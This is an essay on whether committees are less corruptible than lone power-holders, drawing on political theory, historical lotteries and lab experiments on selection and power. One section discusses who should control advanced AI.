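# Are committees less corruptible than individuals who hold power?

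## The claim and what it compares

Whether committees are less corruptible than individuals is a question in political theory, economics and psychology. It concerns how the chance that officeholders will abuse their power depends on how many people share the office and how they came to hold it. The usual claim is that a group of people who never sought power is less likely to abuse it than one person who holds it alone. This claim underlies much of the trust that people place in juries and in citizens' panels chosen by lottery, and it has recently come up in discussions of who should control very capable AI systems.

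The strongest argument for committees is that someone who holds great power alone has usually fought for it, and people who fight for power are more willing than most to misuse it. No one else is in a position to stop them. Ordinary people put in the same position by chance want less from it, and where several people must agree, anyone who wants to abuse the power needs accomplices, any of whom may refuse or talk. An ancient Greek argument compares a large group to a large quantity of water, which spoils less easily than a small one, because one man may be overcome by anger but many are unlikely to be at the same moment. This holds only if the members go wrong independently and most of them are decent to begin with. The objection that they may split into factions is equally old.

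### Four cases, not two

The lone ruler and the committee in this claim differ both in how many people hold power and in what kind of people they are. Suppose a country replaces a general who took office by force with a council of citizens chosen by lottery, and corruption falls. This may be because theft is harder when it needs several votes. Or the general may have been a thief, and a single citizen chosen by lottery would have done just as well. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include a single ruler chosen by lottery or a committee that took office by force.

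| | Sought the power | Did not seek it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | One power-seeker, such as a general who takes a state by coup. Nobody can outvote him and he wants more. | One unselected person, such as an heir who comes to a throne by birth. Nobody can outvote her, but she may want little. |
| Several holders who decide together | A committee of power-seekers, such as a military junta. Each wants more, and each has rivals at the table. | A committee of unselected people, such as a jury. Few of them want more, and no one of them can act alone. |

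"Unselected" means that the route to office did not favour people who wanted it. Rotas, inheritance and sortition (choosing office holders by lot) can all work this way, though imperfectly, because people can often decline and those who accept will tend to be keener than those who don't. A selection effect is a difference between office holders and everyone else that arises from who seeks, wins or keeps office. It is distinct from the effect of holding power, which is the change that power causes in a person.

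A little algebra shows what is at stake. Call the risk of abuse *a* for one power-seeker, *b* for one unselected person, *c* for a committee of power-seekers and *d* for a committee of unselected people. The claim is that *a* is greater than *d*. The gap between them splits into a part due to selection and a part due to number:

*a* − *d* = (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *d*)

But it also splits by way of the committee of power-seekers:

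*a* − *d* = (*a* − *c*) + (*c* − *d*)

The two splits may disagree about how much difference it makes to have several people in power instead of one. If power-seekers on a committee watch one another closely, moving from one of them to several may remove most of the risk. If unselected people are busy or deferential, the same move may remove little of it. But adding people could also help less among power-seekers, if they find it easy to share the gains from corruption.

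The claim can be true even if one of its halves is false. If deciding in a group made people behave somewhat worse, a committee of unselected people might still be safer than a lone power-seeker, but only because of who its members were. The safest arrangement would then be a single unselected person, though hardly anybody proposes this.

### Corruption, power-seeking and committees

Corruption is the use of entrusted power for private gain, or to keep or enlarge that power, against the norms or interests of the people it affects. A lawful act can be corrupt, since people with enough power can often change the law first. A committee that sincerely adopts a ruinous policy has made an honest mistake, which is not corruption. Such mistakes also matter when choosing between committees and single rulers, but assessing them requires different evidence.

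Power-seeking is a disposition to pursue control over others, whether for its own sake or for what it brings. This definition covers both an idealist who wants office to do good and a person who simply enjoys giving orders, though they may not be equally dangerous. The disposition also comes in degrees, so the sharp line between the table's columns is a simplification.

Grofman, in *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority*, uses "committee" for any group that decides by voting. *On Committee Decision Making*, a study in game theory, adds that the group must pick one option from a given set under a specified rule. For a comparison with a single ruler, the body should also be small, so a committee here is a small body whose members must decide together under a stated rule. This excludes a cabinet whose advice the president is free to ignore. It also excludes a set of ministers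 who each run a department as they please, because each holds a smaller power alone.

Members of a committee can have unequal power even when each has one vote. Grofman examined how members can manipulate the outcome by adding or removing options, voting against their real preferences, and changing the order in which options come to a vote. On a committee of seven, a member who writes the agenda can therefore have more control over the outcome than any of the others.

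### Three ways to be corruptible

People who call an office holder corruptible may mean any of three failures, and an office holder can be safe against one but very vulnerable to another.

The most familiar form of corruption is private gain, in which someone in power takes money or gives contracts and jobs to friends. Colleagues help prevent this when it requires a vote or shows up in accounts they read. They help much less when each member has his own budget to steal from.

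Capture is different because it starts with an outsider, who gets the office to serve him through bribes or threats, or by becoming the only source of advice that the holder trusts. The captured official need not want power. A juror might take a bribe because he is in debt, for example. A committee increases the number of people the outsider has to win over, but only up to the number the voting rule requires. Choosing people who don't want power may make capture easier, since a ruler who loves power has a strong reason to turn away any patron who wants a share of it, while somebody who never cared for the office might give it up more easily.

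The remaining failure is seizure, in which those who hold power use it to get more or to make it permanent. An appetite for power should matter most here. On a committee, one member can push the others aside, or all the members can together cancel the election that would have removed them. The need for agreement gives no protection against a joint seizure, since the members agree to it.

The three also differ in how easily their harm can be repaired. If someone steals from an office whose powers remain limited, a successor can often repair the loss, but after a seizure of power there may be no successor to do so.

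### Acton, Plato and Madison

The best-known sentence on the subject comes from a dispute about how historians should judge rulers, not about how to design a constitution. The English historian Lord Acton was reviewing Mandell Creighton's volumes on the papacy, and the two men disagreed about how far to excuse the popes. "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," Acton told him in a letter of 5 April 1887, preserved in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887). Creighton, as Acton understood him, wanted historians to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. Acton replied that any presumption should be against those who hold power, and should grow stronger as their power grows.

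In the next sentence, which people quote less often, Acton wrote that "great men are almost always bad men," even when they have only influence, and that authority makes them worse still. He was asserting both a selection effect and an effect of holding power. He did not try to separate the two, and his evidence could not have done so, because it consists of crimes by famous people, among them Elizabeth I and William III (he added "if what one hears is true"), with no ordinary people for comparison.

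Acton's letter contains evidence both for and against the idea that one ruler is more corruptible than many. He traced the breach with Luther to ideas of papal monarchy that grew after the fall of the Councils, the general assemblies of the Church that had once rivalled the popes. That is about as close as he came to saying that one ruler is worse than many. Yet the worst crime in the letter, the medieval Inquisition, was carried out over several generations by successive popes with a special tribunal and its functionaries, so the involvement of many people did not prevent it. Acton thought the theologians who refused to reform indulgences in 1517 were moved by fear rather than greed. They feared, he wrote, that the whole fabric of authority would crumble if they gave up something it had sanctioned. Their refusal counts as corruption under the definition above, because they were using their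 authority to keep it.

Herbert Butterfield, a later English historian, saw a problem for Acton in the maxim. In a passage that the online library Eliohs reproduces, he remarked that it could excuse and explain a historical figure as much as condemn him. If office corrupts whoever holds it, the holder's crimes reveal less about the holder, and there is less reason to hope that somebody else would have behaved better. That weakens the case for filling a committee with ordinary people.

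Besides power corrupting people and power attracting the corruptible, a third possibility is that power only reveals what people already were. Parul Verma argues this in *The Psychology of Political Power*, on the Blog of the APA. Her main historical example is the Roman emperor Caligula, who governed well for seven months and then terribly. She takes the good months as proof that power did not corrupt him, but they are weak evidence, since power might take seven months to corrupt someone. The view is still worth considering. If people hide their worst traits until they no longer need anyone's approval, no interview will find those traits beforehand, and a lottery will select hidden tyrants about as often as they occur in the population.

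Plato argued for reluctant rulers more than two thousand years before Acton wrote. In Book I of *The Republic* (Project Gutenberg text), Socrates says that good people will not rule for money or honour, but only to avoid the penalty for refusing, which is to live under somebody worse. In Book VII, he says that the state with the most reluctant rulers is the best governed and the state with the most eager rulers is the worst. He explains that people who come to office poor and hungry for private advantage will fight over it, ruining themselves and the state. His remedy is to find rulers who have a better life to go back to.

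All of this concerns how rulers are selected, not how many there are. At the end of Book IV, Socrates says it makes no difference whether one person rules or many, provided they have had the right training. The city tests its future rulers with pleasures, pains and years of study, and Socrates expects very few to pass. Those who do are reluctant to rule because they are exceptional. A person picked by lottery has only average ambition, and Plato gives no reason to expect the same restraint from her. The motive he describes is also a difficulty, because a ruler who serves only for fear that someone worse will rule always has a reason to stay.

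James Madison took a much lower view of office holders in *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay that some editions credit to "Hamilton or Madison" and the Library of America credits to Madison alone. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He argued that each department of government should have a will of its own. Its members should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the other departments, and should not depend on them for pay. They also need the legal means and personal motives to resist when another department encroaches. Madison feared that power would be seized gradually, through its concentration in one place, and he hoped that rival interests would make up for "the defect of better motives".

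This is an argument for several separate bodies rather than for committees. Members of one committee share an office and usually a staff, and often the same people appointed them all. They have no separate departments to lose by yielding to one another. Madison's remarks on factions, if anything, count against small groups. He held that oppressive majorities form more easily in a small society, which contains few distinct interests, than in a large one. His example of a small society was Rhode Island, which is still far larger than a committee of seven. If his reasoning carries over to committees, adding members does little good unless they bring different interests.

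Plato supports the part of the claim about how rulers are selected, and Madison supports, with reservations, the part about how many there are. But the two safeguards may interfere with each other. Plato wants rulers who lack ambition, while Madison needs ambitious ones who will defend their share of power against rivals. A committee whose members never wanted power might have nobody willing to fight when one of them starts to take over.

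### Why AI has revived the question

Even the most absolute rulers have needed many people to carry out their orders, and soldiers and officials could refuse. Advanced AI might remove that dependence. An intent-aligned AI reliably tries to do what the people who control it want. A superintelligent AI far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The people who controlled a system that was both could do without most of the human helpers whose refusal has limited rulers until now. There might be very few of these controllers, such as a head of government, a company's founder, or the council of an international project. That much power would attract the people who want it most, and whoever seized it might never have to give it back. A natural suggestion is to give it instead to a small group of trustworthy people who did not ask for it.

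Whether a committee is less corruptible than an individual depends on several questions that no maxim about power can settle. One is who gets in. If power-seekers are no more common in high office than elsewhere, choosing members by lottery gains nothing, but if they are much more common there, a committee filled by open competition may be made up of power-seekers. Another is how power changes the people who hold it. If it corrupts nearly everyone, members who were reluctant to take power will not stay reluctant. The other questions concern how the committee works. It matters how members' votes combine, how many members it takes to do wrong, and whether they restrain one another or talk one another into things that each would have refused alone. It also matters whether an outsider can buy the votes he needs, whether one member can dominate the others, and who can remove the whole committee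 if it goes bad.

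## Who ends up with power

The usual routes to office could favour power-seekers when people decide whether to stand, when candidates compete, or when the winners decide whether to stay. These advantages multiply, so small ones can have a large combined effect. Suppose one person in ten is a power-seeker, and power-seekers are twice as likely as everyone else to stand, twice as likely to win if they stand, and twice as likely to stay if they win. They would then hold almost half of all posts. There is a fair amount of evidence about who volunteers, less about who wins, and very little about who stays.

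### Who volunteers

In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues built a mock prison at Stanford University and randomly assigned male students to be guards or prisoners. They planned to run it for up to two weeks but stopped after six days because some guards had become so cruel. Zimbardo concluded that a powerful situation can make good people do evil. However, his 24 students came from 75 who had answered a newspaper advertisement for "a psychological study of prison life". Random assignment made the two groups comparable with each other, but not with students who saw the advertisement and didn't answer it.

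For *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, a manuscript published as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Carnahan and McFarland reran the experiment's advertisement in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, offering $70 a day. In other student newspapers, they ran a version without the words "of prison life". They excluded applicants who reported mental illness or crime, in themselves or their families, or repeated fighting or theft. That left 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the other. The prison volunteers scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate and lie to people) and social dominance (support for some groups ranking above others), and lower on empathy and altruism.

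These differences were modest. The largest, for aggression, was 0.68 of a point on a five-point scale. Using personality scores to classify the students correctly identified which advertisement they had answered in 80% of cases, but guessing "not the prison" every time would have been right in 67%, and only 16 of the 30 prison volunteers were identified correctly. The volunteers may also have adjusted their answers to suit a prison study, but when Carnahan and McFarland asked 149 other students to answer as if they were applying for one study or the other, the two groups did not differ on any scale.

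Nobody who answered the advertisement knew whether he would be a guard, and most of them probably expected to be prisoners. So the result shows that a place where some people dominate others attracts a particular sort of person, but it doesn't quite show that such people seek power. Carnahan and McFarland also didn't go on to run a prison, so nobody knows whether their volunteers would have behaved worse than the others.

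Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, came closer to the question by letting people buy power. In her laboratory at the University of Arizona, 193 students each started with $12.30, as did each student's anonymous partner. In each of eleven rounds, a student could spend up to $2 on the right to change the partner's earnings, and spending more allowed a larger change. In some rounds the student could only raise the partner's earnings, in some only lower them, and in others do either. Buying power never made the student any money, so a student who cared only about their own earnings would have spent nothing. Gidseg then sorted the students by what they did.

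| Type | Share of students | Average spending per round | Average effect on the partner per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent (raised the partner's earnings, never lowered them) | 28% | $0.56 | +$0.89 |
| Capricious (raised them in some rounds, lowered them in others) | 37% | $0.93 | +$0.40 |
| Malevolent (lowered them, never raised them) | 10% | $0.85 | −$1.11 |
| Selfish (bought power once at most) | 24% | $0.03 | +$0.08 |

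Capricious students clearly spent more on power than benevolent ones. Malevolent students also spent more on average, but there were only 20 of them, so the difference could be chance. The label "malevolent" may also be unfair to some of them, because a student who has paid for power has less money than her partner, and cutting the partner's earnings makes the two more equal.

Suppose every dollar spent had bought a ticket in a draw for a single post. On Gidseg's averages, the chance of a malevolent winner would rise from 10% to about 15%, and the chance of a capricious one from 37% to about 58%. The chance of a benevolent winner would hardly change. Nearly all the loss would fall on the students who didn't care for power, whose chance would drop from 24% to about 1%.

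Whether that matters depends on how uninterested people would use power they had not asked for, and the experiment provides only limited evidence on this. About a third of them bought power once, and the rest never did. All of those who bought it raised their partner's earnings, by $2.65 on average, which is more than any other type gave when it bought power. Gidseg's students had no rivals to keep out, but she points out that benevolent people outside the laboratory may seek office to keep worse people out, the motive Plato gave his reluctant rulers.

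The attraction of an office also depends on what the holder can get from it. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, had students in India roll dice and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody can tell whether a single report is honest, but a very high total over many rolls suggests cheating. If everyone had been honest, about 1% of the students would have had totals in the top 1% of the range that chance predicts. More than a third did, according to a news report in The College Fix, *Students who cheat more likely to want government jobs study finds*. It also reports that apparent cheats were 6.3% more likely to want to work in government.

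Hanna and Wang also found that cheating on the task predicted corrupt behaviour among serving civil servants, so the task seems to measure something that matters at work. Students who showed more concern for others were less likely to want government jobs. Screening applicants for ability would not have changed their average propensity for corruption.

In Denmark, by contrast, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues found that dishonest students were less likely to want public jobs (*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, 2019). These students cared more about money, and the private sector paid better. Barfort and colleagues inferred that raising public salaries, the usual advice for reducing corruption, would attract more dishonest applicants.

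Perhaps the same love of money draws people towards a government where officials can take bribes and away from one where they can't. Two countries are too few to establish this, since India and Denmark differ in so much else. But if it is right, corruption helps to sustain itself, because a corrupt office attracts the people most likely to keep it corrupt. It would also mean that an entirely new kind of office, with enormous gains and little risk of discovery, might attract dishonest people even in Denmark.

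### Who wins

Competition for power might reward ruthlessness or merit. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compared local and national politicians in Sweden with the population they represent. On average the politicians were more intelligent and better leaders, and they came from a wide range of social backgrounds. This counts against the view that politics attracts only people who could not succeed elsewhere. But this is evidence about competence. An able politician with bad intentions can do more damage than an incompetent one, and voters cannot judge a politician's intentions from test scores.

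Election may also give a leader authority that a lottery doesn't. Reuben and Timko (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Elected Male and Female Leaders and Team Coordination*, put students at a Guatemalan university into teams of five. Everyone's earnings depended on the lowest effort any member made, so working hard paid only if all the others did too. Members could stand for leader, and either a vote or a random draw decided among the candidates. The leader could only send the team a suggestion.

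After the first leader's term, teams with elected leaders reached the best outcome in more than three quarters of rounds, compared with fewer than half for teams whose leaders were chosen by lot. Both kinds of leader asked for maximum effort about equally often, so the difference probably lay in how willingly the others followed. In the first term, though, only teams with elected men did better than the rest, and teams with elected women did no better than teams with leaders chosen by lot. These results are relevant to the drawbacks of choosing leaders by lot, but not to corruption, since the leaders had no way to take anything from their teams.

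### Lotteries in Athens and Venice

Classical Athens used sortition, or selection by lot, on a scale that no state has since matched. Athenians drew lots to choose jurors, most magistrates, and the council of 500 that prepared the business of the citizens' assembly. Council members served one-year terms, and no citizen could serve more than two in his life. Women, slaves and foreigners were excluded, and the men in the draw had generally volunteered. Most magistrates also served on boards, commonly of ten. Because Athens both divided power among many people and chose them by lot, we cannot separate the effects of the two practices from its record alone.

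The Athenians elected their generals instead of choosing them by lot, and a general could serve year after year, as Pericles did. They apparently thought that skill in war was worth the risk of ambition, which weakens Athens as a precedent for filling the most powerful offices by lot.

In Venice the lottery had a different job. From 1268 the Great Council, the assembly of the city's ruling families, chose the doge, the head of the republic, by a procedure that alternated draws and votes:

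1. The Great Council drew 30 of its members by lot, and a second draw cut them to 9.
2. The 9 elected 40 people, and a draw cut these to 12.
3. The 12 elected 25, and a draw cut these to 9.
4. The 9 elected 45, and a draw cut these to 11.
5. The 11 elected 41, and the 41 elected the doge.

The draws picked electors, not the doge himself. A family that wanted to buy the office could not know whom to bribe until very late, and a bribe paid at one stage might be wasted at the next. The election was still competitive, and the winner was usually an experienced politician from a prominent family.

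Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020), in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, cite a historical comparison in which Venice, which chose its doges partly by lot, stayed stable for centuries, while Genoa, which adopted a partly random procedure much later, suffered civil wars among its clans. Venice also surrounded its doges with councils, so its stability can't be credited to the lottery alone.

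The University of Basel used a simpler combination of voting and lots. Powerful families had been getting their own candidates appointed as professors, and a 1718 law was meant to stop them. If two or three candidates qualified for a chair, the university drew lots between them. If more qualified, it divided the professors by lot into three groups. Each group chose one candidate by secret vote, and the university then drew lots among the three.

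### Competition against the lot in a laboratory

Berger and colleagues tested the Basel method in a laboratory in Zurich, with 864 students in 144 groups of six, each with one leader. In a third of the groups, the highest scorer in a general knowledge quiz became leader. In another third, the computer picked the leader at random from all six members, and in the remaining third, from the three highest scorers.

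The leader then played a version of the dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to divide money. She could give all six members 210 units each, keep 220 and give the other five 190 each, keep 270 and give them 130 each, or keep 370 and give them 10 each. Berger and colleagues counted the last two options as abuse of power. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students had said how a leader should divide the money, and the equal split was the most popular answer in more than nine out of ten groups.

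The researchers predicted that winning a competition would make people who were already overconfident more selfish. Among overconfident leaders, the estimated share of selfish choices was 42.3% after a competition, 32.4% after a pure lottery and 10.2% after a combination of the two. These figures come from a statistical model, and the actual counts are less impressive.

| How the group got its leader | Abuse by all leaders | Abuse by leaders who overrated their quiz score | Abuse by the other leaders |
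|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 15 of 48 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 |
| Pure lottery | 14 of 48 | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 |
| Lottery among the top three | 13 of 48 | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 |

Overall, the method of selection made almost no difference. The combined method did well with overconfident leaders and badly with the rest. For underconfident leaders, the estimated share of selfish choices was 55.2% under the combined method and 14.6% under competition. Berger and colleagues set these leaders aside because by their definition only overconfident people can have hubris. That is reasonable in a study of hubris, but group members left with 10 units each are equally badly off whether their leader was overconfident or underconfident.

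The gap between 11 of 28 and 3 of 25 also depends on very few people. With one more selfish leader among the 25, the simple comparison would no longer have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the result looks firmer in the model, which uses the degree of overconfidence. The students also estimated their quiz scores after learning whether they were leaders. A leader who had won the competition knew that she had the best score in her group, which may have raised her estimate. If so, the method of selection partly determined who counted as overconfident.

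The lottery also selected leaders who had scored lower. Leaders chosen by competition had answered 15.5 questions correctly on average, compared with 12.1 for leaders drawn from the top three and 11.8 for leaders drawn from the whole group. Berger and colleagues offer a formal model in which a suitable combination of competition and lottery always beats competition alone. But they assume that a partly random choice completely removes whatever about winning triggers abuse, which is the point in dispute.

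None of the 144 leaders had volunteered to lead, so the experiment can't show whether a lottery keeps power-seekers out. It was about how the way leaders are chosen affects them. At most, it supports the claim that overconfident people may behave better if they know they were chosen by luck.

### Who stays

An hour-long experiment can't show who would choose to stay in office, but that choice can affect who ends up with power. Suppose a fair lottery fills a large council, and 10% of the members it picks are power-seekers. At the end of each term, members may stay or leave, and 90% of the power-seekers stay, compared with 50% of the others. After three terms, power-seekers make up 39% of the original members who remain, even though the lottery was fair and holding power changed no one.

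New draws for the empty seats would dilute this effect, but newcomers would tend to follow the veterans, who would know the files and the staff. Abuse could make the effect worse, because a member with scruples may resign in protest when colleagues start to misbehave. The Athenian limit of two years prevented this sort of drift. However, such a limit also makes members leave just as they are learning the work, so permanent officials, who are not chosen by lot, gain influence over them.

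### Can a committee stay unselected?

The nearest modern equivalent of the Athenian council is the citizens' assembly, in which members of the public study an issue and recommend policy. Organisers invite people at random, but typically only 2% to 5% agree to take part, according to Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020). The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households and chose 110 members from the roughly 1,700 people who said they were willing.

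Organisers usually set quotas so that the assembly matches the population in age, sex, education and so on, but quotas can't correct for an appetite for power. Gidseg found that personality, politics and background barely predicted which students would use power well, so an assembly could match the census in every category and still have too many members who enjoy control.

Suppose again that 10% of the population are power-seekers, and that they accept invitations at a rate of 9% while everyone else accepts at 3%. Power-seekers would then make up 25% of the volunteers. A committee of seven drawn at random from the volunteers would have a majority of power-seekers about 7% of the time, compared with about 0.3% if it were drawn from the whole population. Such a majority is still unlikely, but it is about 25 times as likely among volunteers, and nobody looking at the invitation process would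 see anything wrong with it.

These rates are invented and may well be too pessimistic. Most citizens' assemblies only give advice, so the people who accept may just have free time or care about the topic. If a seat carried real power, more people of every kind would presumably accept, which would make the volunteers more representative of the population. But interest might rise fastest among power-seekers.

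Compulsory service, as on a jury, would deal with the problem directly. But it would also fill the committee with people who don't want to serve, and they may gladly leave the work to any member who wants to do it.

A committee can also lose its independence through the person who appoints it. McFarland and Carnahan (2009), in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, complained that the usual reading of the Stanford experiment neglects both self-selection and selection by others. For a committee, selection by others may be the greater danger. A president who wants a compliant committee can appoint seven modest people who owe him their careers. Although none of them sought power, they may act as a single holder of power on any matter he cares about.

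Drawing lots from a shortlist weakens the president's control of the committee, but how much depends on who writes the shortlist. If each of the seven seats is filled by lot from three candidates, a president who can get one loyal candidate onto every shortlist will have a majority about 17% of the time. If he can get two onto each, that rises to about 83%. Probably the best feature of the Basel system was that a draw decided which professors sat together in each of the three nominating groups, so a powerful family could not pack one group with its friends.

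### Who builds powerful technology

People can gain power without being appointed, elected or chosen by lottery. Whoever first builds a powerful technology, for example, may control it because they built it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what can go wrong even if everyone means well. Several actors can each take a step that would affect everybody, and each judges independently whether it would do good. Only one of them has to go ahead, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about the step.

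If five laboratories could each build something that nobody should build, and each independently had a 0.2 probability of wrongly deciding it was safe, the probability that at least one would go ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. With one laboratory it would be 0.2, and with ten about 0.89.

If the same five must decide by majority vote, three of them would have to make the same mistake, and the probability of that is about 0.06. Five holders are therefore safer than one if they must agree, but much more dangerous if each can act alone. The requirement to agree protects people, so a group of independent actors doesn't count as a committee.

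The calculation assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If they all read the same research and hire from the same universities, they may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where they are either all mistaken or all correct, the probability of a disaster is 0.2 whether or not agreement is required.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that when any one of several actors can take a step alone, each should give weight to what the others think even if no rule requires it, for instance by holding back if most of the others would. This is good advice for people who want to do the right thing, but a power-seeker, whom the others most need to stop, has no reason to follow it. There is an opposite danger when any one actor can block a step, because the most pessimistic of them then decides, and good projects may never happen.

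All this is about error, not corruption, but it affects who ends up with power. The actor who goes ahead is likely to be the one who most underestimated the danger or most wanted the prize. People also select themselves at an earlier stage, because those who think a technology is too dangerous to build tend not to join laboratories that build it. The founders of AI companies, for example, chose to enter such a field.

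Suppose for this reason each builder has a 40% chance of misjudging the danger, compared with 20% for an outsider. If five builders decided by majority and made their mistakes independently, their committee would be wrong about 32% of the time, which is still more often than a single outsider.

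## What holding power does to people who did not seek it

A lottery may keep most power-seekers out of office, but the people it picks still hold power, which may change them. The careers of real officials can't show how much power changes people who didn't seek it, because most officials wanted their posts. The best evidence comes from experiments that assign power at random, and there are few good ones.

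### Why power might change people

In his 1972 paper "Does power corrupt?", the psychologist David Kipnis answered roughly yes. As Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues summarise his view in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), power gives people a sense of entitlement and makes them emotionally distant from those below them, whom they come to see as less worthy. Taking from people who seem to deserve less doesn't feel much like stealing. This account doesn't depend on the person having wanted power.

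The most influential theory in the field is approach-inhibition theory, which Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson put forward in 2003. Guinote and Chen (2018), in *Power as Active Self*, explain it in terms of two motivational systems. The approach system responds to rewards such as food or sex, and makes people cheerful, optimistic and quick to act. The inhibition system responds to threats and punishment, and makes people anxious and cautious. Power is supposed to activate the first system, and lack of power the second. Guinote and Chen cite evidence that powerful people talk for longer, interrupt more, take more risks and overestimate how much others agree with them. These tendencies are not corruption, but an official who notices what she could gain and overlooks what could go wrong is presumably easier to tempt.

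Power may also reduce the attention people pay to others. According to the psychologist Susan Fiske, we pay close attention to those who control what happens to us. An employee has to study her boss, while the boss can get by with a stereotype of her. Guinote and Chen describe a study in which hotel managers spent less time than their subordinates reading about the personal qualities of simulated job candidates, as opposed to details that fitted ethnic stereotypes. But powerful people do pay attention to anyone useful to them. On a committee, that would mean the colleagues whose votes a member needs, not the members of the public affected by the decision.

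There is also an evolutionary argument. Suppose that among our ancestors, men who gained power and used it to take more wives and more meat left more children. A challenger who announced this aim would have had no supporters, and people are not very good liars. So the most successful challengers may have been those who sincerely believed that the chief was corrupt and that they would rule for everyone's benefit, and found out only afterwards how much they liked the privileges. If we inherited this disposition, a person who has never held power can't know how she will respond to it, and her sincere promise to use it well is weak evidence that she will.

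This argument is speculative. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly egalitarian and resist anyone who tries to rise too far above the rest, so there may have been few chiefs with privileges to abuse. The argument also explains a love of comfort and status better than it explains a wish to rule millions of people. Someone who inherits a throne might enjoy the palace and leave the governing to her ministers.

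### Leaders appointed at random

Bendahan and colleagues tested the effect of power by giving people real control over other people's money. They varied this control by changing the number of followers a leader had and the number of options she could choose from. In their first study, they randomly assigned 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders and asked each leader to make one anonymous decision.

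By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190, with 100 points worth $5.60. The leader could instead give everyone 210. She could also choose an option the researchers classed as antisocial, which gave her 50 extra points and cost her followers 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth, "very antisocial" option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost their followers 180 in total. The instructions did not use these labels. The followers were sitting in the same room as the leader.

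| Leader's power | Most selfish option available | Predicted share making an antisocial or very antisocial choice |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 270 for the leader, 130 for the follower | 39% |
| Three followers, three options | 270 for the leader, 170 for each follower | 61% |
| One follower, four options | 370 for the leader, 10 for the follower | 59% |
| Three followers, four options | 370 for the leader, 130 for each follower | 78% |

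Ordinary students took more at other people's expense when they had more power. Chance decided who led and how much power each leader had, so a selection effect can't explain this pattern.

Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let *x* be how far the leader goes in taking from her followers, and let *n* be the most that people consider acceptable. Her overall satisfaction is

*U*(*x*) = *L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

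Here *L* is the money she starts with, and *l* is what she gains from each further unit of taking. The last term is the discomfort of breaking the norm, which is zero while she stays within the norm and grows by *c*(*p*) with each unit beyond it. The crucial assumption is that *c* falls as her power, *p*, rises.

A leader in this model always takes as much as the norm allows, because that causes her no discomfort. She takes more only if *l* is greater than *c*(*p*). If each extra unit is worth $1 to her but feels as bad as losing $1.20, she stops at the norm. If more power reduces that discomfort to $0.80, she takes everything she can. A small drop in discomfort can therefore move her from respecting the norm to taking all she can, although the change would be more gradual if her discomfort rose more steeply the further she went.

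However, Bendahan and colleagues did not measure discomfort, and their results have a simpler explanation. If breaking the norm always feels as bad as losing $5, however much is taken, the leader will refuse the antisocial option, which is worth an extra $2.80 to her, but accept the very antisocial one, which is worth an extra $8.40. Having more followers also spreads the harm, since a leader with one follower takes 60 points from that person, while a leader with three takes only 20 from each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, and reply that politicians who raid public funds also take only a little from each citizen.

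That is a fair reply if the question is whether powerful offices are dangerous, because their holders can gain a lot while each victim loses little. But power may have exposed the leaders to different temptations without changing their character. If so, limiting what an office holder can take should work even on someone who has held the office for years.

### When leaders know the norm

The second study had 168 leaders and lasted longer. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked the students what a responsible leader should do. Everyone heard the results, in which about 81% chose the default, 16% chose the equal split, and 3.33% chose the antisocial option.

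Each leader then made fifteen decisions, in three stages of five. All began with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 leaders picked at random received two more followers, and in the third stage they also received a very antisocial option. The other 96 kept one follower and the same three options throughout.

| | Power stayed the same: no antisocial choices | Power stayed the same: all five antisocial | Power increased: no antisocial choices | Power increased: all five antisocial |
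|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 50% | 14% | 40% | 20% |
| Stage 2 | 51% | 13% | 34% | 25% |
| Stage 3 | 49% | 15% | 22% | 39% |

These are again predictions from a statistical model. Leaders whose power stayed the same hardly changed, so making the same choice repeatedly did not make them less scrupulous. The others changed little enough after gaining followers that it could be chance (*p* = 0.06). They changed clearly when they got the new option, as one would expect if the size of the prize mattered most.

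Bendahan and colleagues also looked at how many leaders kept to the norm they had endorsed. Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option, 46.8% of those with low power never made an antisocial choice in the last two stages, compared with 19.4% of those with high power. The gap may slightly exaggerate the effect of power, since the high-power group was already behaving a little worse in the first stage, when both groups had the same power. The low-power result is troubling in itself, because more than half of these leaders broke a norm they had recently endorsed, for an extra dollar a time and with power over only one person.

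Seven weeks before the experiment, the students had completed a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. Leaders who scored one standard deviation above average on honesty were about a third of a standard deviation less antisocial in their choices at the start (a standardised effect of −0.33). But honesty did not reduce the effect of gaining power. The estimated interaction between the two was 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a protective effect would have been negative.

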